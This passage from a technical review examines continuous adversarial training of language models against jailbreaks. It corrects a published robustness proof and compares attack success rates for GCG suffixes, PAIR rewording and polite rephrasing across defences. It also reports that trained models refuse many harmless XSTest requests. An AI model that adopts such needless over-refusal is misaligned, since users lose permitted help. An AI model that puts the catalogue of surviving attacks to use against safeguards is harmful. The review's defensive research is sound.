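where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the trained embedding matrix. The O notation hides constant factors that depend on the distribution of the inputs. The condition on d means that the embedding step compresses its input, as it does in a language model, where the vocabulary has more entries than an embedding has coordinates. If d were larger than $d_0$, some directions in embedding space would receive no input at all, and only ε would keep the denominator in the proof above zero.

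Fu and Wang prove the theorem for a general covariance matrix. The steps are easier to follow when the coordinates are independent and each has variance 1.

**Separating the attack from the ordinary error.** Half the square of a sum of two numbers is at most the sum of their squares. The robust risk is therefore at most the average squared error without an attack plus the average squared change that the attacker can cause. The ordinary squared error expands to

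$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat y^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\,\hat y\,y_q+\mathbb{E}\,y_q^2$$

The last part is the average squared label, which equals $d_0$ here and does not depend on the trained weights. It becomes the O(1) at the end of the theorem. The middle part measures how well the prediction agrees with the correct answer. It can only lower the total, so Fu and Wang drop it to get a simpler upper bound.

**The factor with M and ρ.** Two quantities are left, the average squared prediction and the effect of the attack. The first equals $\gamma\sum_i a_i^2$. For the second, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

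$$\mathbb{E}\max_{\lVert\delta_i^O\rVert_2\le\rho}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{\text{last }M}y_i\,\delta_i^{O\top}A\,x_q\Big)^2\;\le\;\frac{d_0M^2\rho^2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^d a_i^2$$

Both are multiples of the same sum, so adding them gives that sum times a factor of the form "1 plus the strength of the attack", up to constants.

The published theorem has M in this factor, where the calculation above has M², because one line of the proof counts the combined effect of M shifts as if there were only one. When the attacker alters 20 of 40 examples, the published factor contains 0.0125ρ² and the corrected factor contains 0.25ρ². The correction weakens the bound for long suffixes and agrees with the M² that Fu and colleagues found. It does not change how the bound depends on ε or on the singular values.

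**The fourth powers.** Substituting the formula for $a_i$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^d a_i^2=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\sigma_i^4}{(\gamma\sigma_i^2+d_0\epsilon^2)^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{(\gamma\sigma_{\min}^2+d_0\epsilon^2)^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}$$

The numerator contains fourth powers because $W^E$ occurs twice in A and the risk depends on the square of A. The fourth power of ε appears because the ridge penalty adds an ε² term to the matrix that the model inverts, and the inverse also occurs twice.

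The first inequality introduces the smallest singular value by replacing every denominator with the smallest of them. This makes the fractions larger, so the result is still an upper bound. The second inequality expands the square and drops the positive cross-term. In the exact sum on the left, each fraction depends only on its own singular value and increases with it, so any benefit from a large $\sigma_{\min}$ comes from replacing the denominators.

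### A larger radius and a more even embedding matrix

Fu and Wang draw two conclusions from Theorem 2. The first is that, for a given embedding matrix, training with a larger radius ε lowers the bound on error when the attacker alters the raw inputs, because ε appears only in the denominator. The abstract of *Understanding and Improving Continuous LLM Adversarial Training via In-context Learning Theory*, the version on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives this as the reason that CAT protects against jailbreak prompts made of tokens.

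Increasing the perturbation radius ε barely lowers the bound while ε is much smaller than $\sigma_{\min}$, because the denominator hardly changes. Once ε is much larger than $\sigma_{\min}$, doubling it divides the first term by about 16. The constant at the end of the bound remains however large ε becomes.

Multiplying the radius ε and all the singular values by the same number leaves the bound unchanged. Doubling the length of every embedding therefore has the same effect on the bound as halving the radius. This fits with how Xhonneux and colleagues set CAT's radius, as a fraction of the average embedding length.

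Fu and Wang's second conclusion is that a robust model should have an embedding matrix $W^E$ whose singular values are "not too large nor too small". The attention weights no longer appear in the formula for A, because the proof has already replaced them with their best values, but $W^E$ still enters the bound through its singular values. Reducing the largest ones makes the numerator smaller, and raising the smallest one makes the denominator larger.

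For example, the squared singular values of the toy embedding matrix are 2 and 1, so the total squared length of the three embeddings is 3. With ε = 0.5, the fraction $\sum_i\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4)$ is 4.7. If the squared singular values were 2.5 and 0.5 instead, the total squared length would be the same, but the fraction would be 20.8.

Raising the smallest singular value lowers the bound only if the fourth powers of the other singular values add up to more than ε⁴, because the smallest value also appears in the numerator. A language model's embedding matrix has thousands of singular values, so this condition almost certainly holds at a radius of 0.05.

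Shrinking all the singular values together also lowers the bound if ε stays fixed, because it is equivalent to training with a larger radius. The advice against small singular values is therefore about how uneven they are, so Fu and Wang propose adding a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT's training loss.

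## What the embedding proof assumes and what it leaves unproved

Fu and Wang's proof is about linear regression, so it explains continuous adversarial training (CAT) only if their small model resembles a language model in the respects that matter. The proof also has a gap, because one step treats the embedding matrix as constant although training changes it. A model that can lengthen its embeddings can escape the training attack without becoming more robust to changed inputs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) already cites the proof as theoretical justification for continuous perturbations.

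| | In the proof | In a language model trained with CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Independent Gaussian vectors with numerical labels | Tokens in a meaningful order |
| Task | Predicting a number from examples | Refusing harmful requests and answering others |
| Model | One layer of linear self-attention | Many layers, with softmax and other nonlinear steps |
| Attack in training | A shift of up to ε to every example's embedding, but not the query's | A shift of up to ε to every token's embedding in a harmful prompt |
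| Attack at test time | A shift of up to ρ to each of the last M raw inputs | Replaced, inserted or appended tokens, or a reworded prompt |
| Training loss | A surrogate, averaged over infinitely many tasks | CAT's own loss, on batches of real prompts |
| Training procedure | Gradient flow from special starting weights | In Fu and Wang's experiments, 60 steps from a pretrained model |
| Embedding matrix | Trained, but constant in one step of the proof | Trained in Fu and Wang's experiments |

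### Vectors in place of tokens

In the theorem, the attacker may add any vector of length up to ρ to a raw input at test time, and tokens are not modeled. The proof relates a ball in the input space to a ball in the embedding space through the linear map $W^E$. Fu and Wang defend this setup by comparing raw inputs to one-hot vectors, since a language model also embeds tokens by multiplying their one-hot vectors by $W^E$. Fu and colleagues had already extended this comparison to suffix attacks by treating the suffix as a row of padding tokens that the attacker replaces. Each replacement moves a one-hot vector a distance of √2.

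This defence answers part of the objection. Containment fails for CAT's small ball of embeddings but holds for raw inputs, because the test-time radius ρ can be as large as √2, enough to cover every replacement token.

The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs rather than one-hot inputs, but the proof uses this assumption only to calculate averages of products of inputs. With one-hot inputs, the same algebra would give a solution of the same form, with a different matrix in place of Γ.

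The task captures little of language, as the case of one-hot inputs shows. The hidden vector w would hold one number for each token in the vocabulary. A prompt would list some tokens with their numbers, and the model would have to give the number of the query token. An attacker would replace "tea" with "coffee" and leave the number for "tea" beside it, and the correct answer to the query would stay the same. In a real prompt, a word's effect depends on the words around it, and replacing a word can change the correct answer.

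The proof also does not model word order, because linear self-attention adds up the examples, and shuffling them leaves the prediction unchanged. The theorem therefore does not cover attacks that move words around. Nor does it cover attacks that reword the request itself, because it assumes the query is unchanged. Fu and Wang do, however, include two attacks that do not rely on suffixes in their experiments.

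### Regression in place of refusal

Fu and Wang argue that their training problem and CAT have very similar goals, since both train a model on sequences with adversarially perturbed embeddings. The only difference they mention is that the attacker wants a wrong prediction from the small model and harmful content from a language model.

CAT also trains on ordinary prompts without perturbations, which lets a model learn to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. The regression problem has only one kind of prompt, and the attacker can perturb all of them, so the small model can become robust only by responding less to every example. A language model that did the same would become less responsive to prompts in general, which may partly explain why Vicuna-7B's answers got worse after CAT. The theorem cannot explain how a model learns to resist attacks on harmful requests while still answering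 other questions well.

Fu and Wang justify using linear attention by citing experiments by Ahn and colleagues in which it shared properties with nonlinear attention. According to its title, that work is about understanding how transformers are optimised, but two models can behave alike during training and respond differently to an attack.

The proof's main conclusion depends on linearity, because linearity lets training at a small ε protect against a much larger ρ. A nonlinear network can be flat inside the training ball and steep outside it, and most other tokens lie many radii away.

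Softmax also changes the effect of small attention scores. In linear attention, scores near zero give a prediction near zero. With softmax, scores of zero give every example the same weight, so the output is the average of what the examples contribute. Averaging limits how much one example can affect the output, but it does not bring the output to zero.

Finally, Fu and Wang argue that robustness in the small model resembles robustness to jailbreaks, citing the theory and experiments of Fu and colleagues. Those experiments used text suffixes in training, so they give some support to the suffix attack as a model of jailbreaks, but none to the step from shifted vectors to text.

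### A worked example of the protection

A small case makes the theorem's claims concrete. The figures below follow from Fu and Wang's formulas but do not appear in their paper.

Suppose the inputs have ten independent coordinates with variance 1, so Λ = I and Tr(Λ) = 10. Each prompt has N = 40 examples, and $W^E = sI$, which simply multiplies every input by s. Then

$$\Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1{40}+\frac{10}{40}\Big)I=1.275\,I$$

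and Theorem 1 gives A = aI, where

$$a=\frac{s^2}{1.275\,s^2+10\,\epsilon^2}=\frac{1}{1.275+10\,\epsilon^2/s^2}$$

The model multiplies the average of $y_ix_i$ by a and takes the dot product with the query. On average, the squared prediction is 12.75a², the product of the prediction and the correct answer is 10a, and the squared correct answer is 10. Half the expected squared error without an attack is therefore

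$$\tfrac12\big(12.75\,a^2-20\,a+10\big)$$

With ε = 0 and s = 1, a is 1/1.275 = 0.784 and the error is 1.08. With ε = 0.5, a falls to 1/3.775 = 0.265 and the error rises to 2.80, compared with 5 for a model that always outputs zero.

To do the most damage, an attacker shifts each raw input along the query, forward or backward depending on the sign of that example's label, so that every shift pushes the prediction the same way. The prediction then changes by

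$$\frac{a\,\rho\,\lVert x_q\rVert_2}{N}\sum_{\text{last }M}|y_i|$$

If the attacker can alter 20 of the 40 examples, the square of this change averages 16.4a²ρ². It would average 25a²ρ² if all labels had the same size, but here the average of $|y_i||y_j|$ for two different examples is 2/π times the average squared label.

| Model | a | Error without an attack | Average squared effect of the attack (M = 20, ρ = 1) | Surrogate loss |
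|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0, s = 1 | 0.784 | 1.08 | 10.1 | 4.31 |
| ε = 0.5, s = 1 | 0.265 | 2.80 | 1.1 | 14.70 |
| ε = 0.5, s = 10 | 0.769 | 1.08 | 9.7 | 4.62 |
| Always zero | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 20.00 |

Training against shifts of 0.5 reduces the squared effect of the attack by a factor of about nine (compare the first two rows). All of this protection comes from the smaller a, which also makes the model less accurate when there is no attack.

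The example also shows that Theorem 2 needs the correction from M to M². The published step would bound the average squared effect by 1.25a²ρ², less than a tenth of its actual value, while the corrected step bounds it by 25a²ρ².

### What the surrogate and the dropped term hide

Fu and Wang argue that minimising the surrogate also helps to lower the exact adversarial training loss. It does so in the example, with ε = 0.5 and s = 1, where the exact loss is at least 6.0 with the ordinary weights (a = 0.784) and at most 5.9 with the weights that minimise the surrogate (a = 0.265).

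However, minimising the exact loss would give a different model. For small a, the exact loss is approximately

$$5-10\,a+10.3\,a$$

The second term is the gain in accuracy and the third is the damage from the attack. The damage is slightly larger, and the exact loss is convex in a, so no positive a gives a lower loss than a = 0. Training on the exact loss would therefore produce a model that ignores its examples, while training on the surrogate gives a = 0.265. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar difference in ordinary linear regression.

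The bound in Theorem 2 does not reflect the loss of accuracy, because Fu and Wang drop the term for agreement with the correct answer, which is −20a in the example. Without an attack, their bound is 12.75a² + 10. As ε rises from 0 to 0.5, this bound falls from 17.8 to 10.9, while the actual error rises from 1.08 to 2.80. With that term restored, the bound would also rise, from 2.2 to 5.6.

The published bound is greater than Tr(Λ) for any covariance matrix. A model that always answers zero has a robust risk of Tr(Λ)/2, however the attacker changes the examples. The theorem therefore cannot show that a trained model is better than one that ignores its prompt.

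This limitation is clear under strong attacks. A token swap moves a one-hot vector by √2 times its length. The inputs in the example have a typical length of √10, so a shift of comparable relative size has ρ = √20, or about 4.5. If the attacker can make such a shift to 20 of the 40 examples, the robust risk is at least 101 after ordinary training and between 14 and 26 after training with ε = 0.5. Adversarial training removes most of the risk, but the model still does much worse than one that always outputs zero, whose risk is 5.

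No other value of a would solve this. Near a = 0, increasing a improves accuracy by about 10a but adds about 46a in damage from the attack. Using the examples helps only if an attack on half of them is weaker than about ρ = 0.97, roughly a fifth of a token-sized shift. A language model has more options than this small model, such as learning to recognise and ignore a suspicious suffix, but the theorem does not cover that kind of defence.

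### Longer embeddings undo the protection

In the formula for a, as in Theorem 2, ε matters only relative to the length of the embeddings. In the third row of the table, lengthening the embeddings brings a back to 0.769, close to its value after ordinary training. The attack on raw inputs regains nearly all its strength, yet the surrogate loss falls from 14.70 to 4.62. Training that can change s can therefore lower the surrogate loss by removing the protection.

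The proof misses this in Lemma B.8, where Fu and Wang complete the square to find the best weights. After the squared part reaches zero, the surrogate loss that remains is

$$2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)-2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[P^{-1}W^E\Lambda^3(W^E)^\top\big],\qquad P=W^E\,\Gamma\Lambda\,(W^E)^\top+\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,I$$

(The paper prints the second term with $P^{-2}$ and without the factor of 2.) The lemma treats this remainder as constant, but it contains $W^E$, which training also updates. In the example, the remainder equals 20(1 − a), so it falls as the embeddings get longer.

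A change of scale shows that the problem is general. If we double $W^E$ in any trained model of this form and divide the attention matrix Q by four, ordinary predictions stay the same, because they multiply Q by $W^E$ on both sides, once for the example and once for the query. The effect of the training attack falls by half, because the attack adds its shift after the example has passed through $W^E$, which leaves only one factor of $W^E$. The effect of the test-time attack does not change, because that attack shifts the raw input, which passes through $W^E$ like the rest of the example.

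Repeating this keeps lowering the training loss without making the model any more robust to changes in its raw inputs. The same is true of the exact training loss, so the problem does not come from using the surrogate. When ε is positive, no finite weights minimise the surrogate, and gradient flow cannot converge to any model that gives nonzero predictions. The loss does fall more slowly as the embeddings grow. With ε = 0.5, the surrogate loss falls by about 7 per unit of s at s = 1, but by about 0.06 at s = 10.

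The earlier proof by Fu and colleagues avoids this problem because their model has no embedding matrix, so the corresponding remainder really is constant. They also prove that gradient flow reaches the minimum if the starting weights are small enough. Fu and Wang give no such proof, and their assumption about starting weights does not include $W^E$.

The simplest repair is to hold $W^E$ fixed and train only the attention weights. The remainder is then constant, and a larger ε makes the trained model less sensitive to changes in its raw inputs. Theorem 2 would still compare models with different embedding matrices, but it would not identify the matrix that training produces.

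Even with $W^E$ fixed, the formula in Theorem 1 can fail when the embedding has fewer coordinates than the input. It requires attention weights that satisfy

$$c\,Q\,W^E=P^{-1}W^E\Lambda$$

where c is the corner entry of $W^V$. Suppose there are two input coordinates, with variances 1 and 4, and $W^E=(1\;\;1)$. Q is then a single number, so the left side is a multiple of (1, 1), while the right side is a multiple of (1, 4). No nonzero choice of Q makes them equal. The equation does have a solution when all the input coordinates are independent with equal variance, as in the worked example, or when $W^E$ is square and invertible. In other cases the best Q follows a different formula, but it still shrinks as ε grows. This gap therefore affects the exact solution more than the general conclusion.

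### Normalised embeddings and short training runs

Miyato and colleagues described the same escape route for text classifiers, and prevented it by normalising the embeddings. They replace each word's vector $v_k$ with

$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-m}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},\qquad m=\sum_j f_j v_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\,(v_j-m)^2$$

where $f_j$ is the frequency of word j in the training data. The calculation treats each coordinate separately, so every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 across the words of the training texts. The attack then perturbs the normalised vectors.

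In the toy vocabulary, if all three words are equally common, normalisation moves "tea" from (1, 0) to about (0.84, −1.37). Multiplying the whole embedding matrix by ten multiplies the mean and the standard deviations by ten, so the normalised vector for "tea" does not change. The model can therefore no longer weaken the attack by making all its embeddings longer.

Normalisation also fixes the size of the radius relative to the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues limit the combined shift across a whole text, and they report that a radius of 5 works very well on IMDB reviews. The average review has 239 words, and each embedding has 256 coordinates, so the normalised embeddings of a review have a combined norm of about $\sqrt{239\times256}=247$. The attack can therefore shift the input by up to about 2% of its norm.

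Another remedy is to increase the radius as the embeddings grow. If ε = rs for some fixed relative radius r, the formula becomes

$$a=\frac{1}{1.275+10\,r^2}$$

and s drops out. The relative radius that Xhonneux and colleagues use prevents the escape only if the algorithm updates the average embedding length during training, as in the earlier GPT-2 experiment. A radius based on the embeddings' original length would still lose force if they grew.

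In practice, CAT may be too short for the embeddings to grow much. Fu and Wang train for 60 steps with a learning rate of 0.0002 and change the embedding layer through LoRA, which adds a trainable low-rank matrix to the original weights. They report that, with their penalty on uneven singular values, the mean singular value of the embedding matrix changed by less than 2% on every model. In the worked example, a 2% increase in s would raise a only from 0.265 to 0.272, so nearly all the protection would remain.

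However, Theorem 1 describes the weights that minimise the surrogate, and there is no reason to expect a language model to reach a comparable point in 60 steps. Longer training could bring it closer, but would also give the embeddings more time to grow. Miyato and colleagues trained their classifiers for 10,000 to 20,000 steps, long enough to make the loophole a more serious concern.

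## Training experiments: does robustness to vectors carry over to text?

Training a model on perturbed embeddings usually makes it more robust to text attacks too, but the gain varies widely between attacks. Models trained with CAT resist most adversarial suffixes and ready-made jailbreak prompts, but attackers who keep rewording a refused request still often succeed. No theory so far fully predicts these differences.

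### Word substitution in BERT classifiers

Embedding perturbations protected text classifiers before anyone used them against jailbreaks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared eleven defences on BERT models that classify news articles and film reviews. An attacker could replace up to 30% of the words in an article, or 10% of those in a review, with similar words. No defence had access to the attacker's list of replacements. The table gives accuracy under one of their attacks, TextFooler:

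| Training | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 10.3% |
| Convex hull of synonyms (Dong and colleagues) | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| Larger hull (Zhou and colleagues) | 28.7% | 28.0% |
| Embedding perturbations in a small ball (FreeLB) | 31.6% | 29.4% |
| Embedding perturbations with no length limit (FreeLB++) | 51.5% | 45.3% |

The hull methods did far better in the papers that introduced them, where attacker and defender used the same synonym list. When Li and colleagues ran them with the attacker's list, their accuracy on news articles rose to 39.0% and 44.9%, as expected from the containment arguments.

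A larger region helped FreeLB and FreeLB++, which use no synonym list. In a separate test on news articles with plain projected gradient descent, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% at a radius of 0.01 to 43.6% at 0.1 and 45.2% at 1. The radius here limits the combined shift across the whole text. Accuracy on unaltered articles stayed at about 95%. But with FreeLB, a larger radius did not improve robustness to BERT-Attack, another word-substitution method. Taking too many gradient steps reduced robustness, which Li and colleagues attribute to training on points that no longer resemble the original text.

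Word substitution is a mild test compared with a jailbreak, since every word keeps its position and the correct label doesn't change.

### CAT on five language models

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. GCG adds a suffix, while AutoDAN and PAIR produce more varied prompts, and PAIR rewords the request itself. These are the attack success rates before and after CAT:

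| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

(Their appendix labels the trained Zephyr model as CAPO, but the main text gives the same PAIR result for CAT.)

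CAT made suffix attacks much less effective on every model. PAIR still worked on 31 of the 40 requests for Mistral-7B, down from 36, and its success rate on Phi-3-Mini didn't change. But CAPO, which uses the same kind of perturbation with a different loss, reduced PAIR's success on Phi-3-Mini to zero. CAPO used a smaller radius than CAT did on that model, though it also trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 5. Training on vectors therefore doesn't always give weak protection against rewording.

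Xhonneux and colleagues also tried putting 64 examples of compliance in front of each request. This attack succeeded on every request for Mistral-7B and on 85% for Phi-3-Mini before CAT, and on none for either model afterward. CAT's training data were cut to 256 tokens, and these prompts are almost certainly longer, so no ball around a training prompt could contain them.

Some of the protection depends on how a request is phrased. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands such as "Give instructions", and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that trained models could refuse a command but accept the same request when it began with "Could you please". CAT reduced the success rate of politely worded harmful requests from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral-7B and from 25% to 10% on Phi-3-Mini. These rates may be too low, because the automatic judge sometimes marked harmful answers as safe.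 Phi-3-Mini also answered fewer harmless commands such as "Tell me a story" after CAT, 65% compared with 97.5% before.

### Removing the perturbations and changing their size

The same fine-tuning did not help without perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained models with the CAPO loss on unperturbed prompts, GCG succeeded on one fewer request than before against Gemma and one more against Phi-3-Mini.

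The search for the perturbation can be very short, however. Training with a single step as long as the radius reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the usual ten steps. The difference is only four requests, so one step may be no better than ten, but it was clearly enough to improve robustness. General ability fell slightly more, with a drop of 2.5 points instead of 1.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

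The effect of the radius is less clear. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with CAPO, using relative radii from 0.00125 to 0.3 and several values of β. This parameter sets how far apart training pushes refusals and harmful answers. They measured robustness by the loss on the harmful answer after a GCG attack, which is high when that answer remains improbable. The models ranged from one that was robust but useless to one slightly less robust than the original.

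According to the main text, a larger radius increased robustness and reduced usefulness. The appendix reports the opposite: as the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, the loss under GCG fell from about 14.9 to nearly zero and the MMLU score rose from 0 to about 39%. The main text is more plausible, since tiny perturbations should not ruin a model that larger ones leave intact. But it would imply that the model collapsed at a radius of 0.1, which would also be surprising, because the Gemma model in the main CAPO results had the same radius and still scored 37.5% on MMLU. The experiment shows that robustness and usefulness trade off, but it is weak evidence for Fu and Wang's prediction about the radius.

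Xhonneux and colleagues also report that loss under the vector attack and loss under GCG were almost perfectly correlated, with r = 0.99 and p = 0.0075. These figures imply that the calculation used four models. For four data points, the two-sided p-value of a correlation is exactly

$$p = 1-|r|$$

so r = 0.9925 gives p = 0.0075. With three models the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.08, and with five about 0.0008.

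All the models in this comparison were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, so the correlation may not hold for Llama. It also may not extend from GCG to attacks that reword the prompt. A model that can no longer answer anything would also have a high loss under both attacks, and one or two such models among the four could produce most of the correlation.

Vector attacks with no length limit broke every trained model. CAT had made the models robust only near their training prompts in embedding space.

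### Repeating the experiments

Later tests found smaller gains on some models. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that CAT reduced GCG's success rate on Llama2-7B from 42.5% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues measured 32.5% on the original model, 30% on the released CAT version and 32.5% on a version they retrained. On Llama3-8B, they measured 10% on the original model, 2.5% (one of 40 requests) on the released CAT version and 22.5% (nine of 40) on the retrained version.

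The gains were more consistent on models that started out easy to attack. Retraining reduced GCG's success rate from 77.5% to 22.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 87.5% to 32.5% on Mistral-7B. The success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell to 2.5% on both models.

Results for rewording attacks also vary between papers. *MixAT* reports that PAIR succeeded on 42.5% of requests against a released CAT version of Zephyr-7B, while Xhonneux and colleagues had measured 10%.

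### What text attacks add

*MixAT* best shows what CAT leaves unprotected, because it counts the requests on which at least one of seven tests succeeded. The tests include plain requests, suffixes, human-written jailbreaks and several kinds of rewording.

| Model | No defence | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
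| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

MixAT always perturbs the embeddings, but half the time it starts from a paraphrase of the harmful request instead of the original. The paraphrases come from PAP, which rewrites harmful requests with 40 persuasion strategies.

The attacks that still succeeded after CAT were mostly rewordings. On Qwen2.5-32B, PAIR succeeded on 65% of requests after CAT, GCG on 12.5%, and human-written jailbreaks on none. Training Llama3-8B on paraphrases alone had nearly the opposite effect, reducing PAP's success rate from 45% to 2.5% but leaving GCG's at 52.5%, slightly above the original 47.5%. Hu and colleagues found a similar split when they compared generated prompts with and without vector shifts.

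The combination also protected against attacks that training did not include. The only text attacks used to train MixAT were PAP paraphrases, but on Qwen2.5-32B it also reduced the success rates of PAIR to 2.5% and GCG to 7.5%.

Adding the perturbation to the paraphrase, as MixAT does, seems to help. With DualAT, a variant that alternates between perturbed original requests and unperturbed paraphrases, at least one test attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr-7B and 37.5% for Llama3-8B, compared with 15% and 25% for MixAT. *MixAT* reports that perturbed paraphrases are less similar to the original request than other training inputs are, and closer overall to GCG prompts. This suggests that they cover more of the space from which attacks come, but it doesn't show that they cover the attacks themselves.

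The training that produced these gains also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much. Qwen2.5-32B answered 98.8% of them originally, 42.0% after CAT and 47.2% after MixAT. Both trained models still answered at least 90% of a simpler set of harmless requests, so the problem is easy to miss. A model that refuses most requests that merely look dangerous will also resist many attacks, so a lower attack success rate alone doesn't show that the model understands harm better.

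The largest model in these experiments, Qwen2.5-32B, dates from 2024. The share of successful attacks after CAT did not fall steadily as model size increased. It is unknown whether the same pattern holds for the much larger and newer models that companies now deploy.

### Perturbing later layers

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbations to activations inside the model instead of to embeddings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed it to protect against failures that developers have not found (*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*). They reasoned that later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a small change there may trigger a harmful behaviour even if no one knows which input would trigger it.

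In image classification, training with latent perturbations gave the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. The advantage was much smaller in a text classifier for detecting descriptions of injuries. When Casper and colleagues tested this classifier on adversarial examples written by people, latent perturbations did better than embedding perturbations in the cases where ordinary accuracy and robustness were most evenly balanced, but not in every case.

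Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used latent perturbations that steer the model toward a specific harmful answer, as CAT's do. They perturbed the embeddings and four later layers of Llama3-8B and compared the result with refusal training on unperturbed prompts:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling |
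|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% |
| Refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Refusal training with both kinds of perturbation | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

On Llama3-8B, refusal training without perturbations produced most of the improvement against GCG, unlike in the Gemma experiment. The two studies used different models, losses and training data, so either result may be specific to its setting. Against PAIR, only the version with perturbations helped. The Llama3-8B comparison does not include embedding perturbations alone, so it does not isolate the effect of perturbing the later layers.

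*MixAT* also tested latent adversarial training on Llama3-8B. At least one of its seven attacks succeeded on 40% of requests against the released model and on 67.5% against a retrained one. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how this training changes a model internally.

### Do the perturbations need to be the worst ones?

In k dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of a random perturbation's length typically lies along the gradient. Under the linear approximation, a random perturbation in 4,096 dimensions would therefore have to be about 64 times as long as a worst-case one to raise the loss as much.

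Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, trained models on very large random perturbations. Each perturbation has the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it is added to, and therefore the same length. Its relative radius is 1, compared with 0.05 for CAT on Mistral-7B, though Gu and colleagues perturbed later layers instead of embeddings. After 20 training steps, they averaged the new weights with the original ones to preserve general ability.

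The results varied widely between models. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 62.75% to 15.71% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct but only from 37.09% to 33.37% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The averaging may explain part of the gap, because the new weights count for 50% of the average in the final Qwen model and only 10% in the final Llama model. However, they count for only 20% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of harmful answers fell from 61.98% to 14.73%.

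These tests used plain harmful requests, not optimised text attacks. Gu and colleagues compare each trained model only with the original, so the improvement could come from the extra training on safe answers rather than from the perturbations. The study shows that refusals can improve after training with random perturbations, but not that this training could replace CAT.

A more direct test of direction comes from *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, which trains classifiers instead of chatbots. To save computation, its method calculates latent perturbations on a smaller copy of the model and applies them to the full one. The copy lacks 25% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. In an experiment on film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, the choice of neurons to remove determined whether training worked:

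| Copy used to calculate the perturbations | GCG success after training |
|---|---|
| Full model | 26% |
| Least important neurons removed, judged by activations and gradients | 33% |
| Random neurons removed | 95% |

GCG succeeds 97% of the time against the undefended classifier. Perturbations in the wrong direction gave almost no protection, even though all three versions had the same limit on perturbation size.

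Training also has to update the directions as the model changes. When the *MixAT* experiments used only attacks calculated on the original model, the share of requests with at least one successful attack rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3-8B and from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B.

The classifier study also compares the main training methods on the same task. These are GCG's success rates on film reviews:

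| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 (text) | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| CAT | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Low-rank, circuit-guided method | 15% | 26% | 33% |

CAT did at least as well as R2D2 on all three models, even though R2D2 trains on adversarial text and used 4 to 20 times as much computation per step. More rounds of training might have improved R2D2. Every trained classifier kept an accuracy of at least 94% on unaltered reviews. Excessive refusal might explain a chatbot's robustness, but it cannot explain a classifier's, because a classifier cannot refuse.

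### Which results the theories predict

| Result | Containment | Smoothness | Fu and Wang's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts protect against suffixes | No | Only if the loss stays flat far from the training prompts | Yes, in the small model |
| One step works about as well as ten | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perturbations in the wrong direction fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewording still works after CAT | Yes | No | Not covered |
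| Paraphrases help against rewording | Partly | No | Not covered |
| Models refuse more harmless requests | No | Yes | Partly |

The containment theory correctly predicts that CAT does not protect against rewordings, because they lie outside the training ball. But suffixes also lie outside the ball, and CAT protects against most of them. The theory also explains why training on PAP paraphrases protects against PAP, but not why it helps against PAIR.

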